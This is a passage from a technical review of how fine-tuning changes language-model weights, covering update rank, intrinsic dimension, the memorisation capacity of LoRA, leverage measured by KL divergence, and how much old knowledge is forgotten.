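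Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They add that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A later paper, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), makes this explanation more plausible. It replaced GRPO with a gradient-free search that tries settings of the TinyLoRA coefficients and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Across ten models, with four or fewer parameters, the search matched or beat GRPO. A search over four numbers would probably select a behaviour the model nearly has, and it's hard to see how it could build a new one. In the main case outside mathematics, *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) also changes style, using TinyLoRA to adjust how high a robot holds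 an object while carrying it.

If that account is right, the usual explanation has the causation partly backwards. The task can be learned in few dimensions because the model already knows most of what it needs, and the trained model can succeed only if it keeps that knowledge. But this applies only to the knowledge the task uses. A model could still do algebra after forgetting geography, and Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

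The form of the training data also matters. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, on GSM8K with supervised training and looked for the smallest LoRA adapter that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. The adapter needed 1.5 million parameters when the training solutions were short programs that a computer then ran, 3.9 million when they were brief worked explanations, and 5.2 billion, more than the model itself has, when they were bare answers. Replacing half of the brief explanations with wrong ones raised the requirement from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion. These counts aren't comparable with d90, because LoRA is not a random projection and can't go down to a few hundred parameters, but they can be compared with each other because the questions stay the same. A small update is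 enough when the examples follow a pattern the model can use, but otherwise the model has to memorise them.

### New facts set a minimum

Li and colleagues had already found in 2018 that memorising takes many more dimensions. A network needed only about 750 dimensions to learn the real labels of 50,000 digit images, but when they gave the images random labels, d90 for a network of the same design rose to 190,000. A random choice among ten labels carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so the whole set carries about 166,000 bits. Random labels have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so the trained numbers have to hold that information.

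The same limit applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays and phone numbers. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 208 bits. A random eight-digit number takes about 26 bits, so the parameters could store at most seven such numbers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) trained adapters on random token sequences and found that they stored only 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At that rate, 13 parameters would hold about one eight-digit number, and 100,000 such numbers would need roughly a million parameters.

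Tan and colleagues also compared supervised training with GRPO by hiding secret codes in the training data for a small Qwen model. Both methods trained the same kind of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, which left plenty of room for the codes. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so almost never received a reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore work with a tiny update partly because it teaches the model so little new information.

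The minimum is seldom a problem for ordinary adapters. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 80 million bits, enough for about three million eight-digit numbers. Smaller adapters do fill up. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on increasingly long lists of invented names and phone numbers. Recall fell as the lists grew, and it fell earliest at the lowest ranks.

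## Is the update that training finds low-rank?

LoRA's updates are low-rank by design, so only full fine-tuning can show what rank an update has when training doesn't limit it. An early comparison in *MultiLoRA* (2023) found that the update from full fine-tuning was spread fairly evenly over the singular directions, while LoRA's was concentrated in a small group of them.

Biderman and colleagues calculated the energy rank of Llama-2-7B's update during continued pretraining on Python code, where LoRA and full fine-tuning gave very different results. They did this at eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens. At the first point, the energy rank was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. If the adapter has rank 16, that would be 160 to 1,600 directions out of 4,096. The energy rank kept growing as the model trained on more code. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices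 than in the attention matrices, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

In one attention matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined closely, the update needed more than 1,500 directions to hold 90% of its energy (its squared Frobenius norm), and the pretrained matrix needed a similar number. They saw nothing extraordinary in the fine-tuned matrix's spectrum, the list of its singular values, because adding faint random noise to a matrix gives a similar spectrum. But they illustrated this with a matrix that was already random, so adding noise could only produce another random matrix. Comparing the update itself with noise is more useful. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs about 2,090 directions to hold 90% of its energy, so by this count the update isn't very far from random.

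Biderman and colleagues didn't analyse instruction fine-tuning, but they thought its updates might have a lower rank. They also pointed out that a good low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it.

Researchers who count nearly every non-zero singular value get even higher figures. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared two instruction-following models, gemma-2b-it and mistral-7b-it, with their pretrained versions. The update to every matrix except Gemma's token embeddings had full or nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged, yet they reported update ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix has one non-zero entry in each row and a rank of 4,096.

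Rounding to bf16 can inflate these counts because it adds small, irregular errors in every direction. In Altaf's simulation of this effect for OLMo 2 1B, only 13% of the directions in the preference update and 3% in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. So when a very small update looks full-rank, much of that rank may be rounding error.

### Comparing each count with noise

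Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and applied five measures of rank to the update, the pretrained weights, and the difference between two random initialisations of the model, which is pure noise. The table gives the averages over 168 matrices, as a percentage of the maximum rank. For comparison, the column for M gives the actual values, not percentages, for the small matrix from the start of the report, whose singular values are 4, 2 and 1.

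| Measure | Calculation | M | Update | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at least 1% as large as the top one | 3 | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each taken as a share of their sum | 2.6 | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| Energy rank | Number of directions needed to hold 90% of the energy | 2 | 54.1% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
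| Participation ratio | 1 divided by the sum of the squared energy shares | 1.6 | 38.1% | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 1 divided by the top direction's energy share | 1.3 | 9.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise and well below that of the pretrained weights, but its threshold count is almost the same as that of noise. The measures disagree because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Stable rank depends only on the top direction's share of the energy, while the threshold count gives a direction at 1% of the top one's strength the same weight as the top one. The update's top direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. Most matrices in this model have 896 directions, so an equal split would give each about 0.1%. The directions below the top one still hold nearly 96% of the update's energy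 together.

The threshold is also arbitrary. When Altaf counted only singular values at least 10% as large as the largest, the count fell from 97% to 79% for the update, but only from 99.6% to 96% for noise.

These results also help with the question Biderman and colleagues left open. Altaf's instruction run used only about five million tokens, yet its update had an energy rank of 54%, or about 485 of the matrix's 896 directions. At least in a small model, instruction fine-tuning also produces a high-rank update by this measure.

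The same pattern appears in larger models. Altaf measured 13 released updates, in models of up to 8 billion weights. The threshold counts were between 91% and 99%, and the stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times below noise. Altaf also counted the directions in each update matrix that were stronger than any in a random matrix of the same size and shape. The average per matrix ranged from 22 for Qwen2.5-0.5B's instruct update to 243 for Qwen3-8B's. A rank-16 adapter therefore typically couldn't reproduce even the strong part of these updates.

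Altaf didn't test why updates take this shape, but a possible reason is that many tokens may change a weight matrix in similar directions, and these changes can add up to large ones in a few directions. For a single token, the matrix's gradient is the product of one input vector and one error vector, so it has rank one. The gradient for a whole batch can still have full rank, because Altaf's batches held up to 8,192 tokens, far more than the 896 directions available. Adam also rescales each entry separately, which generally turns even a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step.

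### Scrambled text gives the most concentrated update

A concentrated update could mean that the model has learned something narrow, such as a style of answering. Altaf tested this by training the same models on other data: Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. All the language-modelling runs used the same number of tokens. For preference training, the control used the half-swapped preferences described earlier.

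| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Preferences | 5.3% | not tested |
| Half-swapped preferences | 5.5% | not tested |
| Noise | 43.6% | 35.4% |

The update from instruction training is not unusually low-rank compared with the updates from training on Wikipedia or code, and training on real preferences gives an update of nearly the same shape as training on swapped ones. The most concentrated updates came from scrambled text, which can teach a model little beyond how often each word occurs. In SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of that update's energy. Altaf suspected that the update might mainly be pushing the model towards common words, but the instruction and code updates did that too, so the result remains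 unexplained. A low stable rank is not evidence that the model learned something small or that the rest of it stayed unchanged.

The data has more influence on which directions the update uses. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, using a score that is 1 if the two sets span the same space. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, two runs on different samples of the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, and runs on different kinds of data scored 0.20 to 0.22. Random directions would score about 0.04. Fine-tuning on unrelated data reuses some of the same directions, so the strong part of an update isn't specific to the new task.

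Longer training also spreads the update over slightly more directions. When Altaf trained on code for about 2.6 times as many steps, the stable rank rose from 9.4% to 11.4% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 3.4% to 4.2% in SmolLM2. Biderman and colleagues likewise saw energy rank grow over billions of tokens.

### Updates that come closer to low rank

If the amount of training matters, a very small change might produce an update that is low-rank even by the stricter counts. To test this in *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a language model of 31 million weights from scratch on six invented facts about each of 120,000 subjects. They then used full fine-tuning to change particular facts, mixing in unchanged ones to protect them.

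In updates that changed a single fact, fewer than 40 of the 256 directions held 95% of the energy, whereas a random square matrix of that width would need about 156. The rank was much higher in updates that changed ten facts or taught the model to give the same answer to every question about one relationship. The ten-fact training set combined ten single-fact sets, and each run went through its set once, so the ten-fact runs trained for roughly ten times as long. This may account for some of the increase.

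The rank of the update was also a poor guide to the rank the task needed. Changing ten facts to the same new answer gave a high-rank update under full fine-tuning, but a rank-32 LoRA adapter could make the same change while keeping most of the other facts. Changing ten facts to ten different answers required a rank of at least 64. Fine-tuning only some of the model's layers could also change the facts while reducing the rank of the multi-fact updates, in some cases by a factor of ten. Full fine-tuning seems to use many directions partly because nothing constrains it to use fewer.

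Updates to some image models come closer to low rank without any such restriction. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned models pretrained on ordinary photographs and others pretrained on satellite data. In DINOv3, a strong photograph model from Meta, the update for classifying small pictures had an entropy effective rank of about 5% of the maximum. In the satellite models, the average over three tasks was 60% for attention matrices and 71% for feed-forward matrices. Feed-forward updates had the higher rank in all 38 combinations of model and dataset, as they did in Llama-2-7B.

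The satellite models' updates were also much larger, with relative displacements averaging nearly 50%, compared with about 2% for DINOv3. The effective rank depends on the task even when the starting model is the same. For Aurora, a weather model, it was about 15% when fine-tuning kept the original map resolution. When the model had to forecast on a finer grid, the effective rank rose to 53% in the attention matrices and 76% in the feed-forward ones. Fine-tuning can therefore produce an update confined to fairly few directions, but this seems to require a task for which the pretrained model is already well prepared.

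### What happens to the singular values of W

Some papers examine the fine-tuned matrix W instead of the update, and their results can make fine-tuning look more low-rank than it is. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on common-sense questions. They found that the largest singular values of W grew while the rest barely changed, and concluded that the new knowledge goes into a low-dimensional subspace.

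But an update with a long tail of small singular values could produce the same picture. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W can change by more than the spectral norm of Δ. Suppose an update has one strong direction that lines up with W's top direction, and thousands of weak ones. The top singular value will grow visibly, while the weak directions may cause changes too small to notice on a graph of W's spectrum. Those directions would still count towards the rank of Δ and could affect what the model does.

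Si and colleagues also reported that W's top singular vectors after fine-tuning were nearly at right angles to the old ones, while the weaker vectors stayed similar. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found instead that the top vectors were the most stable in a range of language and image models. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also conflicts with Si and colleagues. It found new top singular vectors, called intruder dimensions, in LoRA models but not in fully fine-tuned ones.

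The size of the updates may explain some of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues found that the leading vector usually stayed in place when the update's largest singular value was small compared with W's. It could also stay in place after a large update that pointed the same way. The disagreement may also come from the method of comparison. Both papers compare the first old vector with the first new one, the second with the second, and so on. If W has singular values of 2.0 and 1.9, an update that raises the 1.9 to 2.1 reverses their order. Both similarities then fall from 1 to 0, although neither direction has changed.

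Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, avoided this problem by matching each singular vector with the most similar one in the other matrix. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 models on mathematics, code, instructions and general text. The singular values of W hardly changed, and most of the change was in the vectors. When they put the original singular values back into the trained models, performance stayed the same, so the new skills didn't depend on changes in those values. Yu and colleagues ran the reverse test on BERT, keeping the new singular values but restoring the pretrained vectors, and performance fell very little. But Yu and colleagues' tasks were simple judgements about pairs of sentences, while Borodin and colleagues trained on 10 to 20 billion tokens for most of their comparisons.

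A stable spectrum is weak evidence that old knowledge survives. The matrix M turns (1, 1, 0) into (4, 4, 0). Another matrix with the same singular values could turn it into (0, 0, 5.7), which has the same length but points in a different direction. Altaf found a similar problem in a real model, where a random update as large as the real one changed the effective rank of W by only 0.5% but ruined the model's arithmetic.

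The rank of an update doesn't determine how well W's leading directions survive either. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 and its predecessor, DINOv2, to find pollution and other features in satellite images of the sea. DINOv3's update had the higher effective rank, 63% compared with 39%. Yet DINOv3 kept more of its 32 leading directions, with an overlap of 0.95 between old and new, compared with 0.77 for DINOv2. The models differ in other ways too, but the comparison shows that a high-rank update can leave the strongest pretrained directions largely intact.

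### Does the weak tail matter?

If the update's weaker directions had no effect on the model's behaviour, full fine-tuning would be low-rank in practice, whatever the counts showed. Borodin and colleagues found that they could delete up to half of the update's directions, starting with the weakest, without significantly reducing the model's quality. This may remove only a small part of the update, since even in a random square matrix the weaker half of the directions holds only about 11% of the energy.

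Altaf tested a light and a heavy cut to Qwen3-0.6B's instruct update. Deleting the weakest 17% of directions, which held 1.1% of the energy, had no measurable effect on school mathematics problems. Keeping only about the strongest 12% of directions removed 59% of the energy and lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%. That is a modest loss for such a heavy cut, but the test isn't very demanding, because the base model already scored about 60% when given worked examples. Altaf also cites earlier work on compressing updates, in which simply cutting them to a low rank hurt performance. The weakest directions therefore seem disposable, but there is no clear point at which the useful directions stop.

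Theoretical work on LoRA often assumes a simpler update than these measurements suggest. *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2025) assumes that the ideal weights for the new task differ from the pretrained ones by a matrix of exactly low rank, and proves that its version of LoRA can recover that matrix. The measurements neither support this assumption nor rule it out, since full fine-tuning could find a high-rank solution even when a low-rank one exists. The proof doesn't apply to tasks that have no exactly low-rank solution.

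The low-rank claim is partly right. Full fine-tuning concentrates an unusual share of its update in a small set of strong directions, and many tasks also have a good low-rank solution. But low rank can explain why old knowledge survives only if full fine-tuning leaves most directions unchanged, and neither finding shows that it does. In language models, the update usually reaches nearly every direction, and the weak directions together hold most of its energy. If the changes in these weak directions do little harm to old knowledge, the reason can't be that the directions are few. It might be that each change is slight, in which case the explanation is the update's size rather than its rank.

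## Why would a small or low-rank update leave old knowledge intact?

The simplest argument that a small or low-rank update would miss what the weights store treats a weight matrix as a linear memory. When the model reads familiar text, a layer receives an input vector k and returns W₀k, which later layers use to recall a fact or finish a phrase. After fine-tuning, the same input gives

(W₀ + Δ)k = W₀k + Δk

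so the old output changes by exactly Δk. If k is at right angles to every input direction of Δ, the change is zero. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves 4,080 dimensions of the input space alone in this way, which is the intuition behind the low-rank explanation.

The trouble is that few inputs lie entirely within those 4,080 dimensions. Suppose k is a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and split it into components c₁, c₂ and so on along Δ's input directions. Each channel stretches its component by its singular value σ, so

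‖Δk‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …

The squared components add up to 1, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared component averages 1/d. The average of the whole sum is therefore the sum of the squared singular values divided by d. This equals the squared Frobenius norm over d, so for a given Frobenius norm, the average doesn't depend on the rank.

For a fixed Frobenius norm, an update's rank affects how unevenly it changes different inputs, but not the typical (root-mean-square) change. With d = 4,096 and a norm of 1, the typical change is 1/64 for both a rank-one update and an update spread evenly over all 4,096 channels. The even update changes every input by exactly 1/64. The rank-one update changes an input aligned with its single channel by 1, which is the most it can change any input. It changes about 5% of random inputs by more than twice the typical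 amount and about 8% by less than a tenth of that amount.

The size of an update does affect how much a layer's output changes on average. By the same calculation, the original output W₀k typically has length ‖W₀‖/64, so the typical change, as a fraction of the output, equals the relative displacement of the weights. For a random input, preference training that moves the weights by 0.1% changes a layer's output by about 0.1%, and supervised fine-tuning on the scale of Olmo 3's changes it by about 15%.

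If the strength of each channel is held fixed, a lower-rank update does less damage because it is also a smaller update. For example, 16 channels with a singular value of 0.1 do 1/256 as much mean squared damage as 4,096 such channels, but the Frobenius norm of the update is also only 1/16 as large.

### Real inputs are not random

The vectors that a layer receives from real text, its activations, tend to have large components in common, whatever the text is about. The mean squared change in the layer's output on old inputs is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, where Δ is the weight update and C is the average of kkᵀ over the old inputs k. The shared components make C larger in some directions than in others, whereas random inputs would make it the same in every direction.

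Suppose every old input has length 1 and a component of 0.5 along one shared direction, with the rest spread evenly over the other directions. A rank-one update of norm 1 that acts on the shared direction changes every old output by 0.5, which is 32 times the typical change of 1/64 for random inputs. If the update acts on a direction at right angles to the shared one, the typical change is about 0.0135, slightly less than 1/64. A full-rank update of the same norm, spread evenly over all directions, still changes every output by 1/64. A low-rank update can therefore change old outputs much more than a full-rank update of the same norm, or slightly less, depending on which direction it acts on.

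Under plain gradient descent, the fine-tuning data decides where it points. Each token adds a matrix built from its input vector x and an error vector e, so the total effect on an old input is

Δk = −η Σ e (x · k)

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the training tokens. (This treats x as fixed, although it shifts a little as the earlier layers train.) The new text disturbs an old input in proportion to how much the two overlap. Text about chemistry and text about geography may overlap little in their specific content, but any shared component appears in both. The error vectors can partly cancel if they point different ways, and Adam's rescaling makes the pattern messier. Still, nothing in the formula steers the update away from directions that old inputs use heavily.

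In whole models, updates also shift some outputs much more than others. Shiromani measured how much released updates shift the outputs at each position in 51,000 tokens of mixed text. The most affected 1% of positions accounted for 11% to 44% of the total shift. Even with random updates to one Olmo 3 checkpoint, the top 1% accounted for about 20%. A random update to a large matrix disturbs all random inputs almost equally, so this unevenness must come from the real activations and from how later layers process them.

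### Damage depends on size and curvature

To follow the effect through the whole network, put all the changes to the weights into one long vector, still called Δ, and let L be the loss on old text. Near the pretrained weights θ₀,

L(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If pretraining has brought the old loss close to a minimum, g is nearly zero and the last term does most of the damage. H has its own set of directions at right angles to one another, each with a curvature λ. If the update moves a distance a₁ along the first, a₂ along the second and so on, the damage is

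½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …)

Suppose a toy model has 10,000 weights, and its old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. An update of length 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5 along the steep direction, by 0.00005 along a flat one, and by about 0.0001 on average in a random direction. Updates of the same size can therefore differ 10,000-fold in how much they raise the old loss. Halving an update's length cuts the increase to a quarter, so small updates are much safer than moderately large ones. Matrix rank doesn't appear in the formula, because a single direction in the full weight space can correspond to a matrix of any rank in each layer.

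The linear memory is a special case in which the old loss is half the mean squared change in one layer's output. The steep directions are then the ones that act on heavily used inputs.

The gradient, or first-order, term isn't always negligible for a particular ability. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this term as adaptation and the second-order term as forgetting, and measures the first-order term on mathematics and on other subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it pointed towards improvement on both in most layers. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, the model's average on six benchmarks of general reasoning, knowledge and safety rose from 41.6% to 43.3%. In two Qwen2.5 models, the first-order term outside mathematics was weaker and changed sign between layers, and their averages fell. An old ability can therefore survive because the update improves it, as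 well as because the loss is flat around the original weights.

### How much does a given distance change the outputs?

Shiromani replaces the old loss with the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the update. The first-order term is then exactly zero, since any movement away from identical outputs can only increase the divergence, and

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Leverage is this quantity for the real update divided by its average for random updates of the same size from the same starting model. A leverage of 100 means that the trained update shifts the outputs 100 times as much, in KL, as a random one would.

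Shiromani also made a stricter comparison, which keeps the magnitude of every entry in the real update but randomises its sign.

| Stage | Leverage (compared with a random update) | Compared with the same update, signs randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Two stretches at the end of pretraining | 0.78–0.95 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.4–5.7 | 3.0–3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 388–1,508 | 264–1,226 |
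| Preference training (DPO) | 378–22,570 | 489–9,844 |

Randomising the signs of the update's entries removes most of its effect without changing their sizes, so most of the effect comes from how the entries combine.

The figure near 1 for pretraining looks odd, because pretraining clearly teaches the model something. Shiromani explains it with a simple model of noisy training, in which random noise pushes the weights hardest along the steep directions, but the loss also pulls them back fastest there. The two effects cancel, so over a long stretch the weights move about equally in every direction. During fine-tuning on new data, the loss on the old text is no longer there to pull the weights back.

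If fine-tuning avoided the directions that matter to the old model, its leverage would be below 1. It is well above 1 for every post-training update in the table, even on Wikipedia articles, which are closer to pretraining text than to most fine-tuning data. On those articles, leverage was 10 to 13 for supervised fine-tuning, 77 to 802 for reinforcement learning and 235 to 6,192 for preference training. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning preserves old knowledge by avoiding what W₀ stores, although leverage includes both wanted and harmful changes in the outputs.

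A small update can shift a model's outputs less than a large one, even if the small update has much higher leverage. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on mathematics and its supervised instruction training started from the same base model. The reinforcement learning update had about 125 times the leverage of the supervised one but moved the weights only 1/128 as far. The formula multiplies leverage by the square of the distance, so the calculated shift in outputs is about 1/130 as large for reinforcement learning.

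In most supervised and preference runs, leverage also falls as the weights move further from their starting values. The table below uses Shiromani's controlled runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B. In that model, a random update shifts the outputs by a KL divergence of about 98 times the squared relative displacement, in nats (natural-log units) per token. The last two columns are calculated from that figure.

| Training and learning rate | Relative displacement | Leverage | Shift from a random update | Shift from the trained update |
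|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 0.0000005 | 0.0013 | 35 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| Supervised, 0.000005 | 0.0060 | 8.0 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Supervised, 0.00005 | 0.037 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| DPO, 0.0000005 | 0.0003 | 509 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| DPO, 0.000005 | 0.0029 | 92 | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| DPO, 0.00005 | 0.030 | 25 | 0.09 | 2 |

For supervised training, leverage falls by a factor of 5 from the lowest learning rate to the highest, but the total shift still grows by a factor of roughly 150. For DPO, the factors are 20 and roughly 430. The figures at the highest rate are rough because the formula is less reliable at that rate.

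Leverage also depends on the training recipe. The published preference recipe had about five times the leverage of a plainer one when both started from the same OLMo 2 1B checkpoint and were compared at the same displacement.

### Random updates of the same size

Altaf tested whether the small size of an update can alone explain why old knowledge survives, by adding random changes to Qwen3-0.6B's base model. Each matrix received a change with the same Frobenius norm as its real post-training update, which on average was 12.7% of the norm of the weights. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5% in two random draws. The same kind of change cut the instruct model's accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%. Many of the damaged models' answers ran past the length limit, but even among the answers that the damaged base models finished, only 7% to 8% were right, compared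 with 63% for the intact model.

A third version gave the random change the same singular values as the real update, but in random directions. Its stable rank was therefore much lower, about 12% of the maximum compared with 34% for pure noise, yet accuracy still fell to 5.8%. This fits the linear memory, where the average damage from random directions depends on the Frobenius norm and not on how many channels it is spread across. However, Altaf didn't try a random update of very low rank.

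Altaf's perplexity measurements fit Shiromani's finding on leverage, that a trained update shifts the outputs more than a random one of the same size. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose on Wikipedia text from 18.1 to 33.1 after a random update and to 50.1 after the trained one. Yet Altaf's random updates broke the model, while the trained one produced a working assistant. Much of the trained update's effect on the predictions was probably the shift to a chat style, which, unlike random errors, doesn't disrupt the steps of a calculation.

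The training objective also favored preserving arithmetic. A model post-trained to solve problems gets feedback on its solutions, so later training steps can correct a change that breaks the arithmetic in them. Abilities that the fine-tuning data never exercises get no such correction. Altaf's test also covered only one small model and one task.

A small enough random update should still be harmless. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one the size of a typical preference or reinforcement learning update would shift the outputs by only about 0.0001 nats per token. The size explanation works well at that scale, but at 12.7% the direction of the update has to matter.

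### Longer pretraining makes the same change more harmful

How small an update must be to leave old knowledge intact also depends on the starting model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights. The noise raised perplexity on web text more in models that had pretrained for longer. With enough noise, this damage eventually outweighed the benefit of extra pretraining, so a model trained for longer ended up worse than one trained for less time.

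The same pattern appeared when the models were fine-tuned on code, mathematics and other tasks at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate reduced the harm, but the models could also learn the new task less well. For four of the six datasets tested, more pretraining eventually made perplexity on web text worse, even with the best learning rate for each new task.

Their theory uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise something new to spoil. If the layers are d wide and the noise has variance γ² per weight, the loss after adding noise changes by at least

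(2dγ² − σ)σ

If d = 100 and γ = 0.1, then 2dγ² = 2. Learning a feature of strength 1 then makes the noisy network worse by at least 1, but a feature of strength 3 can still be worth learning. The features that remain late in pretraining are weak, so learning each one adds more fragility than benefit.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3 points lower on some tests than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. Shiromani found that a random change of the same relative size had 1.5 to 1.75 times as much effect on Pythia-1.4B at the end of pretraining as 43,000 steps earlier, though the falling learning rate over that stretch may have contributed.

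These results complicate the idea that pretraining protects old knowledge by leaving the weights in a flat region, because the region can get steeper, at least late in pretraining. There is also no size of weight change that is safe for every checkpoint, since a change that barely affects one may noticeably harm a later checkpoint of the same model.

### Where the approximation stops working

The arguments from curvature all assume that the update stays close enough to the starting weights for a second-order formula to hold. Shiromani checked this by scaling released updates down and testing whether the shift in outputs grew with the square of the distance. For 10 of 12 preference and reinforcement learning updates, the formula held over the whole update. For Olmo 3's two supervised updates, it held over only the first 3% on Wikipedia text and the first 10% on mathematics, which correspond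 to displacements of roughly 0.5% to 1.6%.

For larger weight changes, damage does not always increase with distance. Shiromani moved Pythia-160M in a straight line from its checkpoint at step 32,000 to its final weights. The shift in outputs reached 2.66 nats at 30% of the way, then fell to 0.40 at the end. Both endpoints are working models, and training evidently took a path between them that avoided the damaging region in the middle.

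A related theory asks when fine-tuning stays close enough for the model's outputs to respond linearly to the weights. In this linearised or "lazy" regime,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

and the change in the output for any input x is a weighted sum over the training examples. The weight on each example includes the dot product of its gradient with the gradient for x. This is the linear memory again, with gradients in place of activations. Fine-tuning leaves an old answer alone if its gradient is at right angles to those of all the new examples, and a small update alone doesn't guarantee that.

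Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove how closely fine-tuning follows this approximation when a penalty pulls the weights back towards θ₀. Without the penalty, their bound on how far the weights move grows in proportion to the training time t. With a penalty of strength λ, it grows as (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which levels off at 1/λ. For λ = 0.1 and t = 100, the penalty reduces the bound by a factor of ten.

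The theorems can't fully explain what old knowledge survives, because they assume squared-error loss and compare the real and linearised models on the fine-tuning examples, not on old text. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always stay in the linear regime. A penalty strong enough to keep it there can stop the model from learning the new task well.

### Protecting the strongest directions of the old weights

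If steep directions are where old knowledge is most at risk, one could try to protect them directly. The Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute, so *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights as a cheap substitute. For each matrix, it adds this penalty to the training loss:

λ‖UᵀΔV‖²

where the columns of U and V are the k strongest output and input directions of W₀, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. The penalty discourages changes to how the old strong inputs map to the old strong outputs, and leaves the rest of the matrix free.

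The substitute is only partly accurate. In the first attention layer of three models, the block formed by roughly the strongest 22% of input and output directions makes up 5% of the matrix but contained about 20% of the squared gradient, which the method uses to estimate sensitivity. That is four times an even share, though about 80% of the estimated sensitivity lies outside the block.

In the experiments, all the weights of each model were trained on mathematics, with and without the penalty, and the resulting models were tested on the six benchmarks outside mathematics.

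| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.6% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.1% | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 47.3% | 41.1% | 42.8% |

The penalty prevented about half of the 7B Qwen model's loss and about a quarter of the 3B model's. Average mathematics scores were also slightly higher with the penalty in all three models, so the benefit didn't come from learning less of the new task. Protecting every direction equally, which amounts to a general pull towards the pretrained weights, restricted the new learning more, so the choice of directions makes some difference. But the 3B model still lost 4.6 points with its strongest directions protected, so most of its forgetting must have come from changes that this penalty didn't prevent.

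## Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning, and what does it cost?

LoRA forces every weight update to have a low rank, so comparing it with full fine-tuning tests whether low rank protects old knowledge. If it does, a LoRA model should forget less than a fully fine-tuned model that has learned the same amount.

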